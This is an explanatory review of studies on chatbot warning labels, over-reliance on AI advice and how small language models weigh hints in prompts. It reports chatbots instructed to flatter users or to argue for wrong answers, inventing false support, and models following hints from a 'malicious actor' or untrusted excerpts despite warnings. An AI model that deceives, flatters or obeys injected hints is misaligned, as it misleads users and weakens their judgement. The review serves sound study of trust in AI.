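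The conditions favoured the warning because two thirds of the answers were false and participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which people using a chatbot normally don't do. Even so, the warned group rated subtly false answers above the midpoint of the scale on average. The warning made people more likely to click "dislike" on false answers but had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared them.

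### Accepting and rejecting advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured whether people accepted advice from GPT-4o. Four hundred Americans answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers arranged for half the logic advice to be wrong.

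One group saw only the advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. For a fourth, they withheld the final answer, so participants had to work it out from the model's argument. The table shows how often people switched to the advised answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

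| Form of advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 |

People who saw the disclaimer accepted less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. The other two changes reduced acceptance of both. Highlighting, for example, lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14. If people reacted the same way to a better system, and it was right in more than about 56% of disagreements, the right answers they missed because of highlighting would outnumber the wrong ones they avoided.

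The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of correct to incorrect advice accepted. The evidence is fairly weak, because Bo and colleagues ran many comparisons and this one barely reached significance. Each group also received correct advice that contradicted its own answer only about 64 times, so the rise from 66% to 71% is a difference of about three answers.

None of the changes significantly affected participants' final scores. Participants got 36% of questions right alone and 46% with advice, while accepting all of it would have given them 50%. If every group started at 36%, the rates in the table imply final scores of about 47% with plain advice, 51% with the disclaimer, 46% with highlighting and 48% with the answer withheld. The differences are small partly because rejecting wrong advice doesn't help someone whose own answer is also wrong.

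On the jars, the disclaimer no longer helped people distinguish good advice from bad. It lowered the share of people who fully adopted unhelpful advice from 32% to 21%, but the share who fully adopted helpful advice also seems to have fallen, from 47% to 39%, although that drop was not significant. Withholding the answer had a larger effect of the same kind, lowering the share who moved at all towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57% and towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%.

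The results may have differed between the two tasks because the advice on the logic questions was easier to check. Participants couldn't consult outside sources, but they could sometimes find the flaw in an argument by rereading the question, while they had no way to count the hidden beans in a photograph. Bo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the jar advice was also longer and more detailed, which may have contributed to the difference.

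The disclaimer had another modest advantage. On the logic questions, people in the disclaimer group who switched to the model's answer gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right. No other group showed this pattern. The disclaimer also added little time, whereas people whose advice lacked a final answer spent much longer.

### Medical students who ignored the warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, they saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other one was correct. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

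Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust. The weight they gave its advice averaged 0.15, compared with about 0.30 in earlier research on advice in general. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. This could mean they thought more carefully, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

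The trial can't show whether students rejected right advice along with wrong advice, because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. A student who kept the first diagnosis may have been just as correct as one who changed it. Despite its title, the trial also doesn't rule out a useful effect. The results are compatible with the warning more than halving the odds that a student would change diagnosis, or more than doubling them. They also come only from sceptical users, and people who trust a chatbot too much have more room to change.

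### Warnings about flattery

People can also trust an AI system less and still come away with the opinion it encouraged. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users whether or not they were right. In a preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with the chatbot, which treated their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Such a chatbot would side with either person in a conflict, so a user who knew this should have given its support no weight.

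Participants saw one of three banners above the conversation, or none in the control group. The first banner only identified the chatbot as an AI. The second added the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also added a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The first banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The other two lowered the moral side of trust by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and the performance side by 0.11. They did not significantly change how far people thought they had been in the right, or their willingness to apologise and make amends.

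Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection", but the contrast between trust and influence is less clear than that suggests. The stronger labels lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's performance. Neither fall in this belief was statistically significant, but the margins of error include effects larger than 0.15, the smallest size the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A safer conclusion is that the labels had small effects on trust and, at best, small effects on judgement.

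*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a similar result from Spearing and colleagues. A message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims an AI had written.

### Warnings about political persuasion

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in two preregistered experiments from September 2026. In both, Americans talked to a language model that was trying to change their political views. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if they had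 started near the middle.

Some participants first read a general warning that language models can make honest mistakes, but can also be prompted to persuade and may present evidence selectively. In the second experiment, another group read this warning plus a sentence naming the side the model would argue for. A control group in each experiment read no warning.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the shift in people's views by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. The absolute reductions were modest. On a 100-point scale, the general warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second. Naming the model's aim reduced it by 3.5 points, which was not significantly different from 3.2. Both of these estimates are uncertain by more than 3 points either way, so naming the aim could still make some difference.

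The warnings had no significant effect on trust in generative AI, which fell by less than one point out of 100. Participants seem to have discounted the model's arguments in this conversation without deciding that AI was unreliable in general. That is reasonable, since the model had been assigned a side and would have argued for it whatever the facts were. The warning also described one-sided evidence, which people could look for in the conversation.

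These results do not show that people made better decisions. The questions were political, with respectable arguments on both sides, so they had no right answer. Every warned participant was also talking to a model that was in fact trying to persuade them. If the same warning appeared above every chatbot conversation, people might also discount accurate, balanced answers. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether such warnings make people more discerning or just more sceptical, and on how they affect beneficial persuasion, such as talking someone out of a conspiracy theory.

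*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found, in an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. The chatbot argued for one side of a political issue, using a prompt that had been especially persuasive in earlier research.

A warning had much less effect in a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). The researchers told one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked those products as "Sponsored". The chatbot's persuasion rate was 55.5%, 5.7 percentage points lower than without the disclosure, and the difference was not significant. People may have noticed the label but still chosen a sponsored product because it suited them.

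### Wording that users prefer

Kelley and colleagues at Google and the Ad Council, which makes public service advertising, asked survey respondents to highlight helpful and unhelpful phrases in sample notices. Respondents marked "AI can make mistakes" as helpful 1.5 times as often as unhelpful, and "Verify the results" 4 times as often. The researchers advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to explain clearly how to check the AI's answers.

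People may like a phrase but not change what they do. About 75% of Kelley's respondents who gave a usable answer said they check AI output at least sometimes, but people may overstate how much they check, as participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedges seem to have done. Some of Kelley's respondents check only when an answer looks suspicious, which catches blatant errors but misses plausible ones. Others don't check because they use AI to save time. One wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

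Still, the preference for advice about checking fits the little behavioural evidence there is. The disclaimer that helped on the logic questions included a request to verify the advice. So did the medical students' notice, but the students had no obvious way to settle an ambiguous case. People who know least about AI and trust it most are the most likely to need a notice. Notices also cost very little, so even a small gain might be worthwhile if they don't put people off right answers.

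That gain may not last, because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually irrelevant. Bo and colleagues, whose participants saw the disclaimer only four times, caution that it might stop working with long use. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of 52 people's ratings of AI answers with disclaimers, likewise recommends testing whether the effect wears off with repetition. Someone who has seen the notice under a thousand satisfactory answers has some reason to ignore it, but will then be unprepared for the next error.

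A company might also rely on a notice instead of making its system more accurate. Blanchard and colleagues point out that organisations that warn users about errors often advertise the same system as reliable, which can cancel out the warning. They also doubt that notices give a company much legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

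Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the research and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered. They see more promise in describing where a system tends to fail. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues on three kinds of task, such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on AI more appropriately. Some of Kelley's respondents asked for this kind of information, such as how often AI is wrong and which topics it handles more reliably.

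Suppose the chatbot described earlier, which gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong, makes 12 of those errors in its 20 answers about drug doses. A notice advising users to look up every dose would lead them to correct 12 errors by checking 20 answers, while checking 20 answers at random would correct only 4 on average. The developer would have to know which topics produced the most errors and revise the notice whenever a new model made different ones.

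## An assistant that was always wrong

Users might also find a chatbot's weaknesses themselves by noticing which answers turn out to be false. Jones and colleagues tested how well people do this in four preregistered experiments. Some participants talked to an AI advisor that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row. They became less willing to follow it if they saw the correct answers, but otherwise it persuaded them as often as an advisor that had been right all four times.

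### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it also moves forwards). They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first three experiments the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to persuade the participant of an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Participants read only that the advisor "may not always be correct".

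The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record of arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They covered questions the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly, and the advisor disagreed with the participant on two of the four. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed, and the main measure was how often participants ended up with its answer. In the first two experiments, the participant felt unsure about this last question, and the advisor was correct about half the time, whatever its earlier record.

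In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the last question, the advisor persuaded 95% of participants when it had always been right before, 80% when it had been right half the time, and 61% when it had always been wrong. Some participants would have changed such uncertain answers anyway. Jones and colleagues assumed that someone with no confidence would switch half the time by chance and that someone with complete confidence never would, which gives a baseline of about 40%. Even the advisor that had always been wrong persuaded significantly more participants than that.

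Whether 61% is too high depends on what participants believed at the start. If the baseline is right, they thought their own answers were about 60% likely to be correct, so they should have followed any advisor they thought was more accurate than that. Suppose a student expects an AI to be right 80% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from 20 trials. Four errors lower the estimate to 16 out of 24, or 67%, and following the advisor is still the better bet. If the belief has the weight of only ten trials, the estimate falls to 57%, and the student's own answer is the better bet. But an advisor that is right 80% of the time makes four errors in a row only about once in 600 tries, so the errors were also a reason to doubt that the usual accuracy of AI applied here.

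Experiment 2 was the same except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers. The advisor persuaded 90% of them when it had always been right, 88% when it had been right half the time and 89% when it had always been wrong.

These students did not believe everything the advisor said. When it disagreed with them during the first four conversations, the advisor that was always right persuaded them 83% of the time, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 53% of the time. There was already a gap in the first conversation, before the advisor had any record, so people were probably reacting to the false claims themselves. Afterwards, they rated the advisor that had always been right as making fewer incorrect statements than the other two. But they did not become warier of the advisor that had misled them. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own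 answer, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

### Why feedback matters

Even without feedback, people can see how often an advisor agrees with them. If you are right about 80% of the questions in some field, a perfect advisor will agree with you 80% of the time and one that is always wrong will agree 20% of the time. Earlier experiments cited by Jones and colleagues found that people can sometimes learn about human advisors this way. That could not work here, because participants had been wrong about half of the first four questions and every advisor agreed with them on half. The design therefore made learning without feedback harder than it is for someone asking about a familiar subject, though it may be closer to what someone faces when asking about an unfamiliar one.

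People can also learn that an adviser is unreliable when its answers are obviously far off, such as dating the American constitution to 1450. But a wrong answer to a two-option question looks no stranger than a right one, and the AI could argue for it.

Experiment 3 tested feedback more rigorously by randomly assigning 420 students to get it or not. It also changed the last question to the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer, so every student it persuaded gave up a right one. Half the students had conversations with the advisor, while the others saw only one line giving the answer that "The LLM Assistant" said was correct. The table shows how many students ended up with the advisor's wrong answer.

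| Advice and feedback | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One line, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One line, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The paper's abstract reports the figures for conversations, which cover only the last question of this experiment. The 10-point gap in the second row is not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a bad record made the advisor more persuasive.

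Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI starts high and that experience mostly lowers it. The table only partly supports this. Feedback cut the influence of the advisor that had been wrong from 48% to 21%, but it raised the influence of the one that had been right from 38% to 67%. With about 50 people in each group, a rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance. In the first two experiments, influence had little room to rise because the advisor already persuaded about 90% of people who had no feedback.

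Students who gave up a right answer to an advisor with a perfect record made the better choice on the evidence they had, even though they had been 95% confident on average. Students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The students with feedback had also just learned that two of their four confident answers were wrong, and that the advisor had been right both times it disagreed with them. Switching failed because the researchers had the advisor give a wrong answer on the last question. Because the feedback in this experiment showed students their own accuracy as well as the advisor's, the design can't separate the effects of the two.

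The assistant's record had an effect even when its advice was one line long. With feedback, the good record increased persuasion by 19 points for one-line advice and 46 points for conversations, but the groups started from such different levels that the researchers' main test found no significant difference between the two effects. People may learn whether a source's answers are worth following, as they would with a light that flashes A or B, without coming to trust it as a conversation partner. Conversation also had a separate effect, persuading 42% of students overall, compared with 17% for the single line.

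### AI advisors and human ones

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The 386 participants were American adults recruited through the website Prolific, and some of them played the advisor. Every advisor argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and everyone receiving advice got feedback. The instructions did not reveal whether the advisor was human, but 94% of people who talked to the AI recognised that it was an AI.

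The AI's answer prevailed in 83% of conversations and the human advisors' in 65%. These figures cover all five conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start, so they overstate how many minds changed. On the last question, where the advisor always disagreed, the results depended on its record:

| Advisor | Had always been right | Had been right half the time |
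|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

A good record made a large difference to the AI's persuasiveness but no significant difference to people's. An AI whose record was no better than chance was about as persuasive as a person with a perfect record.

The human advisors were not experts, and they had to defend answers they often didn't believe or understand. Even when they argued for the right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5% for the AI. One told a participant that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". Someone who hears an argument like that and then learns that the answer was correct has reason to think the advisor was lucky. A perfect record might well have increased trust more if the advisor had been a doctor or a physics teacher.

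The results also bear on the idea that people forgive errors in humans more readily than in machines, as they did in the 2015 forecasting experiments. In the groups whose advisor was right half the time, the AI prevailed in 74% of disagreements in the first conversation and 55% in the last, while the human advisors went only from 50% to 45%. But the machine started higher, as it had in those experiments, and the larger drop was the better response because advice that is right half the time on a two-option question deserves no weight.

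### Why true answers had little advantage

In Experiment 1, the advisor persuaded 76% of people on the last question when it argued for a true answer and 82% when it argued for a false one, a difference that could be chance. Jones and colleagues then combined the first and last AI conversations from all four experiments, leaving out the last ones in Experiment 3, where the advisor was never right. When the AI and a person disagreed, the AI persuaded 81% of people when its answer was true and 71% when it was false, as one might expect, since a false position is harder to defend.

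This advantage grew with people's confidence. According to the researchers' model, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. It grew mainly because the AI's success against people with a right answer fell from 82% to 60% over that range, while its success against people with a wrong answer fell only from 83% to 77%.

To recognize that an argument is false, people need to know something that contradicts it. Someone who doesn't know how air moves in an accelerating car can find either account of the balloon convincing. The AI also invented support, making false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer. One-line advice gives people no argument to check, and in Experiment 3 people without feedback were no more likely to accept it when it was true than when it was false.

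Some false answers were hard for the AI to defend. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asked when the jar is half full, which is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations. People seem better protected on questions they can work through on paper than on questions about unfamiliar facts. This may not last as models improve. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the questions on which GPT-4.5 gave up most.

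People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first, but were no harder to persuade. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. The AI was more persuasive when its first message included flattery, even after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. However, the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

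### Mistakes or deception

After Experiment 1, participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the advisor's false statements were mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. For the advisor that had always been wrong, the average ratings were 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for instructions. The two ratings were nearly identical for the other advisors as well. People who knew the advisor was unreliable could not tell that it was following instructions rather than making mistakes.

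The feedback showed only that an answer was wrong, not whether the assistant was mistaken or misleading on purpose. Four wrong answers in a row were some evidence that it was deliberate, since an advisor guessing between two options would do that only one time in 16, while one instructed to mislead would do it every time. But an honest advisor with ordinary misconceptions could also easily be wrong four times, because the questions mislead many people. Only 19% of students in a preliminary test got the hardest one right.

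The distinction matters because an advisor that guesses gives useless answers, but if it always argues for the wrong side of a two-option question, you can get every question right by choosing the other option. Outside the laboratory, a user who thinks a shopping assistant has made an honest mistake might recheck one price, while a user who suspects that it steers people towards certain products should stop accepting its recommendations without checking them.

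### How far the results apply

The first three experiments tested students at one American university, and Jones and colleagues studied what happens without feedback only in those students. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so they may have made less effort than they would over a medical or financial decision. They had five short conversations in one sitting, while regular users may have hundreds over several months and learn from errors they discover later. The questions were also deliberately hard.

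The advisor also differed from an ordinary chatbot in that it was instructed to win the argument, and it defended false answers that the same model could have corrected if asked. A chatbot that errs by accident may hedge or back down when a user objects. But a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten gives users far fewer errors to notice than one that is always wrong. If people without feedback can't tell an advisor that is always right from one that is always wrong, they are unlikely to tell 90% accuracy from 80%.

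In everyday use, feedback usually falls somewhere between a verdict after every answer and none at all. A programmer can run the chatbot's code and see it fail within seconds. Someone who takes its advice on a job application may get a rejection weeks later, but the rejection could have many causes. Someone who asks about a historical event may never find out that the answer was wrong.

### What users question in real conversations

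Transcripts give some idea of which answers users doubt. In the chatbot conversations Biswas and Lin analysed, users questioned more than a quarter of the checkable answers they replied to. Biswas and Lin divide these replies into checking, where the user asks for a source or confirmation, and challenging, where the user says the answer is wrong or offers a different one. Challenges are the better sign of outside feedback, because a user who offers a correction has another source of information, even if it is only memory.

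The researchers compared how often each kind of reply followed answers with and without certain features, adjusting for topic, model and length. A figure of 2 means the feature doubled the ratio of that kind of reply to replies that just continued the conversation.

| Feature of the chatbot's answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of part or all of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| A written-out web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
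| Disclaimer about the answer's limits | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mention of research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Hedge | 1.10 | 1.04 |

The figures for web addresses come from a version of the analysis with cruder controls for the model. None of these associations is necessarily causal. Contentious questions may lead chatbots to add links and disclaimers and also lead users to argue more, whatever the answer looks like.

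Users expressed only slightly more doubt after hedged answers, although hedges are meant to prompt doubt. In technical conversations, users asked for confirmation somewhat more often after hedged answers and challenged them less often. Overall, the features of an answer predicted the user's reply poorly, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The topic, the purpose of the first message and the position in the conversation scored 0.59.

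Much of the questioning came from a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five usable exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations made up 14% of those that began with a request for technical help and 5% of those about writing. Biswas and Lin did not test why, but technical users often get the kind of feedback that participants had in Experiment 1, because a faulty program, unlike a dull paragraph, produces an error message.

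Users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 35% of the time, compared with 10% for users who had just accepted one. Only about 6 of those 25 percentage points depended on the order of replies. The rest of the gap remained when the researchers shuffled the replies within each conversation, because some conversations contain more disputes than others. A challenge may therefore make users only a little warier of the next answer, which would fit the behavior of the students who resisted an advisor's false claims and then trusted it as much as before.

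The transcripts don't show whether the answers were right, so a low rate of challenges could mean that users missed errors or that there were few to find. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that gave the answer. About half of the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments asked their advisor probing questions, and an advisor defending a false answer usually kept defending it.

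### Who looks elsewhere

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded the sources people looked up outside the chatbot, which chat transcripts miss. Their 199 participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. They could also use any other source. A web search button was next to the chatbot, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

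The decision to check depended mostly on the person. 82 people visited pages other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who generally trusted chatbots visited other sources less and sent the chatbot more messages. Everyday users probably check less than this group, because the participants had agreed to install a tracking tool and had a search button in front of them.

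Checking other sources did not reliably lead people to the right answer. People who visited a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had written questions on which sources conflict, such as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Many sources point to an Estonian law of 2000, while the researchers' answer was 2009, so a quick search could seem to support the chatbot's wrong answer. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so they may simply have been better at such questions.

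Half the participants had a chatbot with a warm style, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people with a neutral chatbot did. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth encourages over-reliance, but the estimated effect of warmth on agreement with right answers was nearly as large and only just missed statistical significance. Warmth may make people more likely to agree with any answer, right or wrong, in which case the harm depends on how often the chatbot is wrong.

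### False answers from organisations

Someone who asks a bank's or hospital's chatbot about the institution's rules has particular reason to expect a correct answer, and may have little chance to find out if it is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of how people respond to false answers from such chatbots. Their review relies mostly on related research, such as experiments with AI search tools, quizzes and simulated medical advice.

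They separate three steps a user might take: suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to act on it. Each can happen without the others. All 18 studies in their main table examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. A study that records only the final decision can't show whether people who accepted a false answer missed the error, noticed it but didn't bother to check, or checked and found nothing. These failures need different remedies. A link to the relevant policy would help people who noticed the error but didn't check, but not people who never doubted the answer.

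One experiment in the review did follow the process. Liu and colleagues planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's answers while 77 people used it for quizzes, summaries and travel plans. The people who relied on it most tended to copy whole paragraphs without reading the task properly, and some accepted false information even after visibly hesitating over it.

Blanchard and colleagues also found no study that compared different kinds of content in one experiment, so it is unknown whether people are warier of an organisation's chatbot when it states a price or a legal deadline than when it gives general advice. Such wariness would be useful because it doesn't depend on the answer looking wrong. A customer who always looks up refund rules will catch a false one even if it sounds convincing.

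A customer who doesn't check what a company's chatbot says may discover an error only when the company rejects their claim. Few people use one company's chatbot often enough to learn from such experiences how reliable it is. Lawyers get clearer feedback, because opponents and judges can look up the cases they cite, but it comes after they have filed the document. By May 2026, a public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite had listed 1,434 legal cases involving material that AI had made up.

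## Telling a language model how reliable a source is

Language models also receive advice that may be wrong. A prompt, all the text a model receives before it answers, can include a user's opinion, a passage from a web page or the output of another program. Researchers can add a sentence about how reliable the source is and see whether the answer changes. They can also ask the same question hundreds of times, with the model keeping no memory of earlier attempts, and measure how the sentence changes the probability of each answer. Researchers can rarely do this with people, because people remember the question.

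### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested three small models that write out their reasoning before answering: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, they picked 800 four-option exam questions and one option per question, which could be right or wrong. They added a hint naming that option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" Other versions replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". Qwen and Gemma answered each version 500 times, and SmolLM3 200 times.

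All three hints made the named option much more likely. The dog's hint raised that option's log-odds by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, and the friend's hint had almost the same effect. The professor's hint raised them by an average of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma.

The average shift hardly depended on the probability the model gave the option without the hint, at least between 10% and 90%. Adding 2.40 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 11, so the same hint would raise an option from 10% to 55%, from 50% to 92%, or from 90% to 99%. The probabilities of the other three options also stayed in roughly the same proportions to one another. If a model gave B twice the probability of C before a hint for A, it generally still did afterwards.

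Bayes' rule predicts this pattern for a source that spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, so the models' responses to hints had roughly the right form. However, a dog's opinion should have no effect on how they answer an exam question.

The effects of the hints differed greatly between questions, which the averages don't show. When the dog's hint had a large effect on the answers to a question, the friend's usually did too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. Guo and colleagues could therefore predict the effect of one source's hint on a question quite well from the effects of the other two. This suggests that much of the response depends on the question and the suggested option, whoever gives the hint.

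Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems with suggested answers and did not find a constant shift. For each extra unit of log-odds that a model had given the suggested answer beforehand, its log-odds afterwards were only 0.20 to 0.65 units higher. A constant shift would make this figure 1, and in the experiment with the dog it was between 0.92 and 1.09. On the arithmetic problems, the models therefore partly discarded their earlier view, as well as moving towards the suggestion. The two teams' results may differ because Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities directly from the model, while the other team counted final answers after the model had reasoned about the question.

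### The right response to a stated accuracy

In their next experiment, Guo and colleagues stated the source's accuracy as a percentage. The prompt described an independent predictor that was right, for example, 25% of the time and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. It then gave the predictor's answer.

Let *r* be the predictor's accuracy. If X is the right answer, the predictor will name it with probability *r*. If another option is right, the predictor will name X with probability (1 − *r*)/3, because it spreads its errors over three options. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of X by the ratio of these two probabilities, so

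shift in the log-odds of X = log[3*r* / (1 − *r*)]

At *r* = 25%, the predictor is guessing and is equally likely to name X whether or not X is right, so the shift is zero. A predictor that is right less than 25% of the time does worse than guessing, so its choice of X is evidence against X. The shift is −1.85 at 5% and +4.04 at 95%, a difference of 5.89.

With two options, the 3 in the formula becomes a 1, which gives the simpler case of a source that says A or B. The rule for that case is to accept advice when the source's reliability exceeds your confidence in your own answer. With four options, the rule still works if you think the other three are equally likely, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose you are 70% sure of A and think the only alternative is B. A source that names B then needs to be right only about 44% of the time for B to become the better choice, because many of its errors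 would have been C or D.

### What the small models did

The table compares the shifts that Bayes' rule requires with the average shifts in Gemma and Qwen, on 200 questions for each model.

| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

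Raising the predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% increased the shift towards its choice by only 0.40 in Gemma and 1.46 in Qwen. Even when the prompt gave the accuracy as 0%, Gemma moved towards the predictor's choice by 1.72 and Qwen by 2.00.

The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the accuracy that would justify each shift. Gemma responded to the 5% predictor as if it were right 60% of the time, and to the 95% predictor as if it were right 69% of the time. It relied too much on bad predictors and too little on good ones. Qwen treated the 5% predictor as if it were right 81% of the time, which was far too much reliance, but its response to the 95% predictor was about right, matching an accuracy of 95%. When the prompt described a predictor that was always right, Gemma still chose another option in 22% of its answers.

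The method understates very large shifts, because 200 answers are too few to distinguish a probability of 99.9% from 100%. This may explain some of the shortfall at high accuracies, but it cannot make a fall look like a rise.

Suppose a model gives an option a 40% chance, and a predictor that is right 10% of the time then chooses that option. The option's odds should fall by two-thirds, from 2:3 to 2:9, which lowers its probability to 18%. The team did not test a stated accuracy of 10%, but the shifts at 5% and 25% suggest that the probability would instead rise to about 75% in Gemma and 90% in Qwen.

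Perhaps the models had some reason to doubt the description, since people seldom mention a prediction unless they think it is useful, and most hints in real exam questions are meant to help. The models did not treat a very low accuracy as evidence against an option, but they could treat an explicit statement that way. When the hint was that a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

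### Malicious sources and distrust warnings

A prompt can also describe a source's motives. Guo and colleagues replaced the professor with "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The log-odds of the option this actor named rose by an average of 0.44 in both models, although they should have fallen, because someone who knows the answer and wants to mislead will name a wrong option. The increase is much smaller than the dog's, but enough to raise an option from 40% to 51%. It would be the right response to a predictor that is right 34% of the time, which is somewhat better than guessing.

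The shifts behind this average also varied a lot from question to question, and on some questions the model moved away from the named option. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes rejected the suggestion because of the actor's intent and sometimes treated it as an instruction.

The team then put the professor's and the dog's hints inside an excerpt that supposedly came from a question-and-answer website. In half the prompts with an excerpt, they added a warning before it that it was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its suggested answer. Without the warning, the hints added between 2.0 and 3.7 to the log-odds of that answer. The warning removed about half of this effect, leaving between 1.0 and 2.1, whereas a model that obeyed it would have shown no effect. Even the smallest remaining effect, from the dog's hint on Qwen, would raise an option from 40% to about 64%.

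Orchinik and Rand's warnings about political persuasion also removed about half of the effect, which in their study was an AI's effect on people. But their participants read arguments, some of which may have deserved weight, while the excerpt in this experiment contained only an opinion.

The way developers train models may explain this trusting behaviour. Suppose that training rewards a model whenever it gives the hinted answer, whatever the source, and penalises it for straying too far from its original behaviour. The model then does best by raising the log-odds of every hinted answer by the same amount, which is the reward divided by the strength of the penalty. The team tested this on a tiny model with artificial questions and two sources, one informative and one not. After being rewarded equally for following either source, the model followed both, but it followed the informative one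 more.

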